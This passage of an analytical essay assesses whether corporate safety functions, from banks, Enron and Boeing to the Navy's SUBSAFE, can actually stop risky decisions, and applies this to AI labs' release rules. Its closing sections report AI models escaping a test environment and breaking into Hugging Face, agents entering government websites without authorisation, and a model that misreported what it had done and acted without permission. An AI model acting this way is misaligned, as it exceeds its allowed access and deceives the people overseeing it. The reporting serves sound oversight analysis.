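These results conflict less than they seem. Only one of the six parts of Ellul and Yerramilli's score records whether a bank had a CRO position. By 2008 every bank in their sample had a CRO or an equivalent, so the differences between banks' scores in the crisis came almost entirely from rank, pay and the board committee. The other two studies mostly measured whether the position existed. Together, the studies suggest that creating the position does little by itself, and that higher rank and pay for the CRO go with lower risk. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) notes that JPMorgan Chase had both a risk committee and a CRO when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy that year.

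But none of the studies tested what happens when somebody forces a bank to give its risk officer more rank and pay, so a cautious culture may still be the cause of both the strong office and the low risk. An outsider judging a company can treat a senior, well-paid risk officer as a good sign either way. But a regulator could require the higher salary without making the bank any more cautious.

Risk may also be the wrong thing to measure. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues argue in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* that a good committee need not make a bank less risky, since directors who trust their information may reasonably decide to take more risk. They too found that setting up a committee does not reduce risk on average. Large banks that set one up before 2010 afterwards had smaller losses on their worst days but more volatile share prices. Large banks that waited until the law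 required one showed no reduction in risk.

The researchers also interviewed the chairs of risk committees at 14 banks, who said that they spent about half of their meeting time on regulatory matters and rarely disagreed with management over risk policy. The researchers took the interviews as evidence of active oversight because the chairs sought information directly from the CRO. But a committee that approves whatever it sees would also rarely disagree with management, and the chairs had an interest in describing their own work favourably.

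### The US Navy's submarine safety programme

The bank studies show little about how a safety function stops an organisation from doing something. Cases where the function did constrain the organisation can show more, although choosing cases because they succeeded biases the evidence in the opposite direction from choosing failures.

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people on board. The Navy thinks a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Thresher had about 3,000 joints of the suspected type. During its last stay in a shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the vessel, and found that 14% were substandard. Thresher went back to sea even though that rate implied more than 400 bad joints in all.

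Within two months the Navy had created SUBSAFE, a programme meant only to keep water out of submarines and make sure they can surface if it gets in. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Over the next 40 years it lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. At the old rate it would have lost about 13. Some of the improvement must come from better submarines, since many of the earlier losses were of quite primitive ones.

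The programme divides power among three offices. A technical authority sets the standards and decides whether to allow exceptions. Programme managers, who are responsible for cost and schedule, can choose only among designs that the technical authority has found acceptable. A separate safety office audits everyone's work. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) reports that when programme managers complain that the requirements will stop them from delivering a submarine, the requirements prevail. At Lehman, by contrast, the executives who wanted the deals could also raise the limits.

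SUBSAFE also puts the burden of proof on those who want to sail. Before sea trials, an admiral or an official of similar rank must receive evidence that the work on the submarine meets the requirements, such as welding records and signed test results. Each item must be verifiable. If the record of a weld is missing, the Navy will not certify the submarine, however good the weld is. The programme doesn't accept calculated probabilities of failure, because people usually cannot verify them. The certifying official must also check that all the responsible offices agree, and discuss and resolve any dissent.

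The same rule applies to later changes. Anyone who opens up a critical part of a certified submarine has to record what they did and show that they restored it. Boeing's factory had a similar rule, but the workers who opened the door plug did not follow it. Boeing's engineers also did not redo their failure analysis after strengthening MCAS.

Sullivan acknowledged that the programme had decayed for a time. A review in the mid-1980s found that past success had bred complacency and that people had begun to treat standards as goals. The Navy had been auditing individual submarines but not the organisations that built and maintained them. It then began to audit every level, including its own headquarters, with teams of 20 to 30 people drawn mostly from other sites in the programme. Every year, staff listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Many designers and senior managers also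 go on the sea trials, so their own safety depends on the welds.

In January 2005, USS San Francisco hit an underwater mountain at speed. One sailor died, but the hull did not flood and the submarine returned to port under its own power. The collision is better evidence about SUBSAFE than the loss record alone, because it tested what the programme is supposed to protect.

Evidence can still be false. In 2021 a metallurgist at a foundry that made steel castings for Navy submarines pleaded guilty to faking strength tests, which audits had missed for decades. The Navy also has advantages that a company lacks. It has no competitor about to launch the same product, and its engineers know fairly well how steel and pipes fail. Leveson thinks most of the programme's features could work in private industry, and notes that private contractors already do much of the work. She thinks the main difference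 is in the organisations' basic goals.

### Peer pressure among nuclear power companies

American nuclear power companies have shareholders and budgets to worry about. In 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. An accident at any plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them, so each company had a reason to care how the others behaved. People who want AI companies to be run like nuclear plants often have this arrangement in mind.

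About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watching people work. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The grades are not public, but the chief executives learn them at a private annual meeting. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how uncomfortable the meeting was for the head of a company with a poor grade, who had to face people who understood exactly what it meant. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

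US plants ran at less than 60% of capacity in 1980 and at about 90% by the early 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

Peer pressure and regulation worked together at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where pressure from INPO seems to have removed the owner's top executives, but only after the regulator, the NRC, had closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting its owner to change much. In 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and the chief executive and the president soon left.

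INPO depends on the nuclear industry for funding, as Arthur Andersen depended on Enron. But a nuclear company that dislikes its grade has much less power over INPO than Enron had over Andersen, because all the companies fund INPO together and leaving would put the company's insurance at risk. INPO also reports its findings directly to the chief executive, whereas Andersen apparently withheld its partners' worst doubts from Enron's board.

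Neither INPO nor the NRC caught a leak that went on for years at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the pressure.

### Goldman Sachs and the mortgage market

No outside body forced Goldman Sachs to be careful with mortgages. In early December 2006 its mortgage desk lost money ten days in a row. The losses were small, but David Viniar, the chief financial officer, called traders and risk managers together on 14 December to go through the positions. They decided to get "closer to home", meaning the bank should reduce its exposure to subprime mortgages. It did so over the next few weeks, while Lehman was raising its limit.

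Goldman could react this early partly because it revalued its positions at market prices every day, and a group independent of the traders checked those prices. Traders at any bank are reluctant to admit that an asset has lost value. At UBS, by contrast, the risk system recorded the CDO positions at zero, so there was nothing to alarm anyone. Goldman's control staff also had high standing, and a senior executive acted on a run of small losses.

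It is less clear that caution was the motive. The day after the meeting, Viniar wrote that there would be "very good opportunities" as the markets went into greater distress. The Senate subcommittee that had investigated Enron's board reported in 2011 that Goldman went far beyond reducing its exposure. The bank moved from a bet of about $6 billion on a rise in mortgage securities in December 2006 to a bet of about $10 billion on a fall by February 2007. Management at times let the mortgage desk exceed its own risk limits while it built up that second bet.

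Goldman meanwhile kept selling mortgage securities to its clients. In 2010 it paid $550 million to settle a Securities and Exchange Commission fraud case over one such deal, and admitted that its marketing material was incomplete. It also took $10 billion of public money in October 2008, as other large banks did.

Goldman's risk function constrained its traders in December 2006, and the bank was much better off for it. It protected the bank but not the clients who bought the securities. The losses that prompted the meeting were Goldman's own, and the bank saw them daily in dollars. A company whose product mainly endangers other people gets no such signal, and could have an excellent risk function of this kind without making anyone else safer.

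## The warning signs and how much each one proves

Goldman Sachs sometimes let its mortgage desk exceed risk limits in early 2007, and Lehman's executives exceeded their firm's limits for much of that year. A breached limit is a reason to look harder at a risk function, but it doesn't prove by itself that the function is ceremonial. How strongly it suggests this depends on how often firms with working risk functions have also breached their limits.

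Seven warning signs appear to varying degrees in the three failed cases. In the table below, Lehman represents the banks because investigators documented it far more fully than HBOS or UBS. The last column covers organisations whose safety functions did constrain people: the US Navy's submarine programme SUBSAFE, the nuclear industry's inspection body INPO, and Goldman.

| Sign | Lehman | Enron | Boeing (737 MAX) | Functions that held |
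|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal that held | Present on the largest deals, unknown on others | Present on Fastow's deals, unclear on others | Present on MCAS, unknown on other systems | Absent at SUBSAFE and Goldman |
| Limits or rules changed when they would have bound | Present | Present (three waivers of the ethics code) | Absent, but Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis after the redesign | Partly present at Goldman, which allowed breaches |
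| Reviewers' pay and careers set by those they review | Present | Present for staff under Fastow, unclear for the risk group | Present | Largely absent at SUBSAFE, unknown at Goldman |
| Bad news filtered before it reaches the board or regulator | Partly present | Partly present | Present | Present at a SUBSAFE supplier that faked steel tests |
| People who object moved or dismissed | Disputed | Present for an auditor, disputed for others | Unknown, though staff feared it | Unknown |
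| Largest risks left out of scope | Present | Present | Present | Partly present at SUBSAFE, by design |
| Outside check depends on the company | Partly present | Present | Present | Partly present at INPO |

Only the gap in scope is clearly present in all three failures, and a working function also has a version of it. "Unknown" and "unclear" appear often because investigators studied the decisions that went wrong. Nobody has counted the smaller deals that Lehman's risk staff may have stopped or the designs that Boeing's representatives sent back.

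### How to weigh a sign

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured how common these signs are. Ellul and Yerramilli came closest in their study of banks, but they combined rank, pay and board oversight into one score, so their results don't show how common any single sign is.

Suppose an assessor thinks a company's safety function is equally likely to be ceremonial or working, as if it were drawn at random from 100 ceremonial functions and 100 working ones. If a warning sign appears in 80% of the ceremonial functions and 40% of the working ones, 120 functions have it, and 80 of those are ceremonial. Finding the sign therefore raises the probability that the company's function is ceremonial from 50% to 80/120, or 67%. If the sign appeared in only 10% of the working functions, 90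 functions would have it, and the probability would rise to 80/90, or 89%.

The sign is equally common among ceremonial functions in both versions. The versions differ only in how common it is among working functions, and a study of three failures provides no evidence about that.

The same calculation is quicker in odds:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × (share of ceremonial functions with the sign ÷ share of working functions with it)

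The ratio in brackets is 2 for the first sign and 8 for the second. The result also depends on the starting point. An assessor who began at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, would reach 33% after seeing the first sign alone and 67% after seeing the second alone.

Two warning signs are weaker evidence when they have the same cause. Suppose the head of safety reports to the executive in charge of products, who sets the safety staff's pay and edits their reports to the board. Control over pay and control over reports are two signs, but both come from one reporting line. Suppose also that, among 100 ceremonial and 100 working functions, each sign appears in 80 of the ceremonial ones and 40 of the working ones. A function with the first sign then has a 67% probability of being ceremonial. If the signs were unrelated, 64 ceremonial and 16 working functions would have both, and the probability would rise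 to 80%. But if the second sign appears in 90% of the ceremonial functions with the first, and in 75% of the working ones with it, then 72 ceremonial and 30 working functions have both, and the probability rises only to 71%.

A refusal that held is evidence that a function is working. Suppose 10% of ceremonial functions and 60% of working ones have a well-documented refusal on an important decision, whether or not they show the first sign. Of the 120 functions with that sign, 8 ceremonial and 24 working ones would have such a refusal. For a function with both the sign and a refusal, the probability that it is ceremonial would be 8/32, or 25%, down from 67% for the sign alone.

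So one good refusal can outweigh a fairly common warning sign. It would count for less if companies learned what assessors look for and staged refusals of products they had already decided to drop. A refusal is also evidence only that the safety function has authority, not that its tests are good.

### A record with no refusals

The document to ask for is a list of the releases or deals that the safety function stopped, delayed or changed, with the emails and drafts written before each decision. Asking staff is often quicker. In September 2001, three months before its bankruptcy, Enron collected anonymous comments from employees (Enron, 2001). One wrote that in 1998 and part of 2000 the risk group "was not able to turn a deal down" and did not get enough time to review deals, although senior management presented it to Wall Street as an empowered and separate control. A single anonymous comment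 from an unhappy employee is weak evidence, and it seems to conflict with the complaint that Vince Kaminski's analysts behaved like cops and prevented deals, which suggests that they did stop some.

A record with no refusals may just mean that a strict review deters people from submitting bad proposals. It may also be luck, especially if the record is short. Suppose a working function refuses one major release in ten and a ceremonial one never refuses. The working function would still approve eight releases in a row about 43% of the time (0.9 to the eighth power). If the function was initially judged equally likely to be working or ceremonial, eight releases without a refusal would raise the probability that it is ceremonial to about 70%, and thirty would raise it to 96%.

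This sign carries over less well to AI labs because they make few major releases, while banks approve deals every week and aircraft makers certify thousands of parts. An assessor can get a longer record by including smaller decisions, such as when the safety team made the product team strengthen a safeguard or held back a feature, as long as the company had to give something up.

### Limits that move

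An assessor can check for this sign by comparing every dated version of the limit or rule with the dates on which the company came close to breaking it. The records of each change should show who proposed it and who approved it.

Companies sometimes have to change a limit because they have grown, or because the rule was badly drafted or measured the wrong thing. Even SUBSAFE allows exceptions, though the managers who want the submarine delivered can't grant them on their own authority. Raising a limit is therefore weak evidence that a risk function is ceremonial if the company planned the increase before it needed one and someone outside the business approved it. It is much stronger evidence if the increase followed a breach and was approved by the people who caused the breach.

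Comparing the rule with what the company told outsiders about it also helps. According to Valukas, Lehman told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it was still developing limits on single transactions, but that its businesses were already operating as if they were in place. Its oversized loans in 2007 showed that this was no longer true.

This sign applies well to AI labs, because a lab writes its own safety framework, much as Lehman wrote its own limits. Even where a law requires the framework, the company usually chooses most of its contents. But the innocent explanation is also stronger for a lab, because knowledge about AI changes quickly and it would be odd never to revise the capability thresholds. The most useful single fact is probably when the revision was made relative to the test results. A lab that loosens a threshold before testing its next model may have learned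 something, but a lab that loosens it a week after the model crossed it needs a very good reason.

### The largest risks left out of scope

An assessor should write down the company's five or so largest dangers before looking at what the safety function covers, because a list drawn up afterwards tends to follow the company's own categories. The assessor should then compare the list with the function's agenda for the past year. At Lehman, the list would have included commercial property, which the stress tests left out. At Boeing, nobody re-examined the assumption about how fast pilots would react.

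A safety function can have a narrow scope for good reasons. SUBSAFE's narrow remit probably helps it to be strict, and the Navy has other programmes for other dangers, such as its reactors. A gap in scope matters when nobody else is responsible for the danger, and the quickest way to find out is to ask for the name of the person who is.

An airliner endangers no passengers until it flies, but a company can use an AI model internally for months before releasing it, for example to automate its own research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and Pistillo, April 2025) reported that governance of this internal use appeared to be absent for the most advanced systems. Companies may have changed their rules since then. An assessor should ask when in a model's life the framework first applies, and whether staff used the current model before that point.

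### Who sets the reviewers' pay

Nearly every in-house reviewer gets a salary from the organisation under review, as SUBSAFE's auditors do from the Navy. If all ceremonial and all working functions share a feature, its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and it doesn't help distinguish them. The fact that a company pays its own safety team is therefore weak evidence that the team is ceremonial.

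It is more informative to ask whether a product's manager sets the pay, appraisal or next job of the people who judge the product. The organisation chart won't show this, so the assessor needs the bonus rules and the names of those who write the appraisals. The assessor can also ask reviewers what would happen to their bonus if the next launch slipped by three months.

Some conflicts of interest don't depend on pay. The Senate Commerce Committee described a GE engineer who had to both prepare engines for a conformity test and run the test on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He said this crossed a line. A lab would create the same conflict if it asked the people who train a model to run the tests that determine whether it is released.

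Shares can have a similar effect. Enron's directors received much of their pay in stock options, and a governance expert told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that an option has no real downside because its holder can lose only the hope of getting rich. Safety staff who hold shares or options in an AI company gain from a successful launch even if they report straight to the board. There may be no clean solution, because taking away their equity would make them lower-paid and less senior than the people they have to argue with, and in the bank data a well-paid risk officer was associated with lower risk.

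### Bad news that arrives late or incomplete

The Andersen partner Thomas Bauer told the U.S. House of Representatives about an Enron vehicle called Chewco, which had to meet the 3% test for outside money to stay off Enron's books. Enron showed him a loan agreement and papers describing $11.4 million of outside money, exactly 3%, and assured him in writing that he had everything. Four years later he saw a two-page side agreement, signed on the same day as the loan, that set aside $6.58 million for the benefit of the bank that had put up the $11.4 million. That left only about $4.8 million at risk, or 1.3%. Bauer had an obvious interest in blaming Enron, but his account shows that withholding two pages can be enough to mislead an auditor.

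A regulator sometimes learns about part of a problem and doesn't ask about the rest. In June 2008 the SEC learned that Lehman was counting a $2 billion deposit at Citibank as available cash, though withdrawing it would have disrupted Lehman's business. The SEC disapproved but did not order Lehman to stop, and it did not ask whether Lehman had other deposits like it, though Lehman had one of $5 billion at JPMorgan.

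Boards and regulators can't read everything, so somebody has to summarise, and an early test result that staff leave out may be wrong. To tell editing from filtering, an assessor can compare drafts with final versions and see whether staff cut more bad results than good ones. If they drop both about equally often, they are probably just shortening. The assessor can also check what reviewers have a duty to pass on. Boeing was not required to tell the FAA about the test pilot who took more than 10 seconds to react. The House investigators thought the omission inexcusable and wrote that it "argues strongly for a disclosure requirement", as Business Jet Traveler reported.

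An outside assessor with access to an AI lab's model can repeat the lab's tests and compare the results, whereas Bauer, Enron's auditor, had no way to discover a hidden contract. Repeating the tests only works if the assessor gets the same version of the model and enough time with it.

### Objectors who leave

If five people at a company object in writing to a release and one of them has left a year later, the departure proves almost nothing. When 20% of all staff leave in a normal year, the chance that at least one of the five would have left anyway is 67%. If four of them have left, the chance that at least four would have left anyway is below 1%. Both figures assume that the five decide independently, which colleagues who share a grievance may not. A list of everyone who objected, with their jobs before and afterwards and the normal turnover for similar staff, is therefore better evidence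 than news stories about a single resignation.

An objector's transfer or departure can have many innocent explanations. The transfer may be a promotion, the objector may also be bad at the job, or a rival company may have hired them away. Departures are even weaker evidence at an AI lab, where turnover is high and safety researchers may have several other offers. What researchers wrote when they left can be better evidence than the departure itself, unless the company made them sign an agreement to keep quiet.

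The absence of punished objectors can mislead too, because it may mean that people kept quiet. Jordan Mintz, an Enron lawyer, discovered that Jeffrey Skilling was not signing the approval sheets for deals with Andrew Fastow's partnerships. Mintz testified that Rick Buy, the chief risk officer, advised him against raising the arrangement with Skilling, saying "I wouldn't stick my neck out." Mintz did send Skilling a memo in May 2001 but got no reply. He also hired a law firm with no ties to Enron to examine the partnerships, but he never went to the board. Enron did not dismiss him.

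A good safety culture would have made it easier for Mintz to persist. But *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from earlier disasters, warns against treating culture as a device a company can install. It says culture makes it legitimate for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the pilot still has to do it. So a policy that encourages staff to speak up is not evidence that anyone has stopped anything.

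### An outside check that needs the company

Senator Susan Collins asked Robert Jaedicke, who had chaired Enron's audit committee, whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management. He said no, and added, "they would not last very long if they did that." Other outsiders had similar reasons not to be candid. John Olson, a securities analyst who had declined to recommend Enron's shares for over ten years, testified that banks earning fees from Enron kept rating the shares favourably almost until the end, while the price fell from about $90 towards zero.

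The assessor's contract should show who pays, who chose the questions, who can end the arrangement, and who can withhold or edit the findings. Payment by the company proves little on its own, since INPO's industry funds it too. An assessor is in a much weaker position than INPO if one company can drop it next year and edit its report.

Public funding doesn't make an overseer fully independent. The FAA didn't need Boeing's money but did rely on its engineers. House investigators concluded that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020).

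The SEC supervised Lehman under a voluntary programme for investment banks, though a bank that left would have come under European supervision instead. After the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March 2008, the SEC and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York placed teams inside Lehman to monitor it daily. The Baseline Scenario's *a few words on lehman* (2010) quotes the bankruptcy examiner, Anton Valukas, and recounts that Lehman failed two new stress tests designed by the New York Fed, named "Bear Stearns" and "Bear Stearns Light". The New York Fed saw itself as a lender and left regulation to the SEC, whose chairman later said that it had authority over only one Lehman subsidiary. Valukas told Congress that the agencies gathered information and monitored Lehman, but that "no agency regulated". The teams inside Lehman had better access than almost any outside assessor gets,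 but their presence changed very little.

The Lehman case may be the closest match for an AI lab that voluntarily admits embedded assessors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have argued for third-party audits because of the problems with voluntary self-governance. An audit that the company arranges for itself only partly solves those problems, because someone outside the company must also be able to act on a bad result.

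### Where AI labs differ from the three precedents

Aviation and banking had agreed measures of danger and long records of loss. A bank can check a 99% value-at-risk model by counting the days when losses exceed the model's figure. There should be about five in 500, and if there are 25, the model is wrong. Aircraft engineers work to a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours and can learn from decades of accidents. AI labs have few agreed measures and hardly any record of the worst harms. Nobody can check a forecast against a count of how often models that passed their tests went on to help someone build a biological weapon.

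Without such a record, means-ends decoupling is harder to detect at a lab than at a bank, but it can be hard to detect elsewhere too. UBS had an agreed measure but entered its worst positions as zero, and Boeing's hazard rating for MCAS looked orderly until two aircraft crashed.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, make a similar point from the 737 MAX, the Three Mile Island accident and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Normalization of deviance means that people come to accept departures from a standard because nothing bad has happened yet. Barkett and colleagues argue that organisations building AI face the same pressures, and that they could comply fully with their safety processes and still cause a catastrophe. MCAS fits that description well. But their cases are all disasters, so they can't show how many organisations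 faced the same pressures without having a disaster.

Near misses can partly make up for the missing record of losses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors examine whether a company looks for hidden faults before they cause an incident, and not just whether it has policies. The 737 MAX shows how information from a near miss can be lost. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS activated on the same aircraft because of the same faulty sensor. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that the captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches that had saved the flight, and the next crew did not know about them.

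An assessor can ask a lab for its log of near misses and for what the lab changed after each one. A long log may mean that people report near misses, so an empty log would be more worrying at a company that tests powerful models every week.

The labs also differ from the three companies by openly stating the dangers of their own technology. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored 12 companies' published frameworks, quotes xAI's warning that advanced models without safeguards could "lower the barrier to entry for bad actors" and its description of loss of control as one of the most salient risks of AI. Lehman, by contrast, announced its "largest ever" pool of ready cash three months before it went bankrupt, and Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system.

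This openness makes some checks easier, because the company has already written part of the list of dangers that an assessor needs to find gaps in scope. Its directors can also hardly say later that nobody warned them. But a general warning is easy to issue and can make a company look responsible, so ceremonial and working functions may produce such warnings about equally often. In the same study, 8 of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for risk culture, which covers practices such as safety drills and talking to engineers about early signs of trouble. The scores were based on what the companies had written, and their practice could be better or worse. A lab that published a specific failed test before a launch, and then delayed the launch, would give much stronger evidence of a working safety function than one that warned about AI in general.

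### The order of work

An assessor with limited time should first find out who has the authority to stop a release, which uses of a model that authority covers, whether anyone has exercised it, and who can change the rule. Most of the answers are in documents, and a bad answer makes the other warning signs less urgent. For example, who sets the safety team's pay matters much less if the team can't stop anything.

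The next stage is to check independence, because people can hold a power but risk too much by using it. Enron's deals with Fastow's partnerships required Buy's approval, yet he advised a colleague to keep his head down. This stage takes longer because it depends on interviews and on personnel records that companies are reluctant to share.

Outside checks come last because their value depends on the answers to the earlier questions. An assessor's bad finding is useful only if somebody inside the company or at a regulator has the power to act on it, and Lehman's monitors had no such person. Journalists and outside researchers often have to work in the reverse order, because the assessor's published report is the only document they can get. They can still ask which decision the company changed after reading it.

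## Checking whether an AI lab's safety rules can stop a release

An assessor can start by asking who may halt training or a release, who may overrule that person, what result triggers a halt, and whether the lab has ever halted either one when doing so hurt its business. A lab's published safety framework usually gives the formal answers to the first three questions. To answer the fourth, an assessor needs the lab's announcements, news reports and, if possible, internal records from before the decision.

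### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger.

An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and the planned safeguards. It decides whether the framework covers a model and whether the tests need a deeper follow-up, but it can only make recommendations on releases. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, is responsible for "making all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". That person appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without hearing from the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The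 group has no veto, unlike the technical authority in the Navy's submarine programme.

At OpenAI, only the board can reverse a chief executive's decision to go ahead with a release. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, but the Preparedness Framework doesn't require the chief executive to tell the committee when he or she rejects the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Enron's directors had the power to stop Fastow's deals but didn't use it, and Lehman's directors learned of limit breaches months late. An assessor should ask how quickly OpenAI's committee would hear of a disagreement, and whether it has ever heard of one.

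### What triggers a halt

Before releasing a model that reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The rule for Critical is stricter because it also applies during development. If a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards and security would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, the halt ends when OpenAI finishes writing the standard. Other passages require the safeguards to be in place during development, but OpenAI itself judges whether they are good enough.

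Zach Stein-Perlman critiqued this version in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* when OpenAI published it in April 2025. He thought it was clearer than the old one about how tests and safeguards fit together, and much better on the risks of using a misaligned model inside the company. But he concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment", because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work. OpenAI has no figure for "sufficiently minimize" comparable to the maximum failure rates that aircraft engineers have to meet.

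OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI. Under it, OpenAI deploys a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable, adding measures to reduce the risk first if necessary. It covers disasters starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while the *Preparedness Framework* is concerned with thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI still decides what is acceptable. Unlike Lehman's limits, though, the framework has legal force, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes and allows fines of up to $1 million for a violation.

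### Who decides at the other labs

The other large labs have also kept the decision inside the company. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 sent the plan for handling a dangerous model to internal councils for approval. Meta's framework, from the same month, relied on senior decision-makers and required them to stop developing a model that reached the critical risk level. xAI's framework of August 2025 made employees called risk owners responsible for particular risks.

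Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and the other labs may have changed theirs, so an assessor should check the version in force on the day of the decision. A council is probably harder for one executive to override than a single official, unless all its members report to that executive.

### The Astra pause

The first public test of OpenAI's Critical threshold came in the summer of 2026, with a model called Astra.

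| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| July | During testing, OpenAI models escape their isolated environment and break into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, and pauses Astra work that doesn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and a hold on its largest planned run |
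| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI classifies Astra as Critical and declares its safeguards sufficient for release |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. The model often has tools and can run code during this training, so a capable model can do damage before its release.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to the company's research. It gives no dollar figure, but it estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Because OpenAI has to supply that computing power for as long as the monitoring continues, the monitoring is better evidence of commitment than a single short pause.

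Some of the safeguards also made the product worse for customers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cyber abilities at first. Monitors would stop activity that looked unauthorised, and OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The other safeguards had to catch the roughly one in twelve that Astra didn't refuse.

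OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, with tempting targets placed around an extremely hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56% of trials, while Astra did so in none.

### Whether the rule caused the pause

The break-in alone might have caused the two-week pause. In August OpenAI attributed its slowdown to both the break-in and Astra's test results. But in September it said the two-week pause came after the break-in and was meant to make its training systems more secure. Almost any company whose software had just broken into someone else's computers would stop and check its own. The slowdown had also begun before the announcement about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that earlier that week, OpenAI staff told a security conference the company was deliberately slowing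 research to improve security.

The measures of 7 August are better evidence for the rule. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded only the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. It restricted work on Astra, although Astra had played no part in the break-in, and added monitoring whenever the model used tools. A threshold written more than a year earlier thus seems to have changed, within about a day, how OpenAI handled a particular model.

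But OpenAI did not fully halt Astra's development. It paused the activities that fell short of its new security rules and continued others, including some training. OpenAI could reply that on 7 August it had only failed to rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, and that the new rules were the standards the framework called for. That reading is reasonable, but it leaves the word "halt" with very little meaning. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. When it classified Astra as Critical, it used the 2025 definition and did not mention having finished an update.

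Nothing public suggests that the government asked for this delay, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. OpenAI also had no obvious commercial reason to slow down while competitors kept going. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented behaviour that might require such a pause. Axios also noted that both companies were slowing some work and that "neither is stopping".

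The Astra episode is therefore fairly good evidence that OpenAI's rules can delay a model and add to its cost, but weak evidence that they can stop a release, because the company was already saying by 10 August that it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It later released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

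On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the company had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. The new model was better than earlier ones at writing and finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to act without the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

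This is the strongest publicly known refusal at any of the labs. The product was nearly finished and had a planned release date, researchers objected for stated reasons, and OpenAI abandoned the release instead of postponing it by a few days. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI has not published what the decision cost.

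The decision was also convenient in some ways. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. Another incident with a newly released model would have been very damaging. AI executives were due at the White House the next day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. The company may have announced the decision that Monday because of the meeting, but that doesn't explain the researchers' test results.

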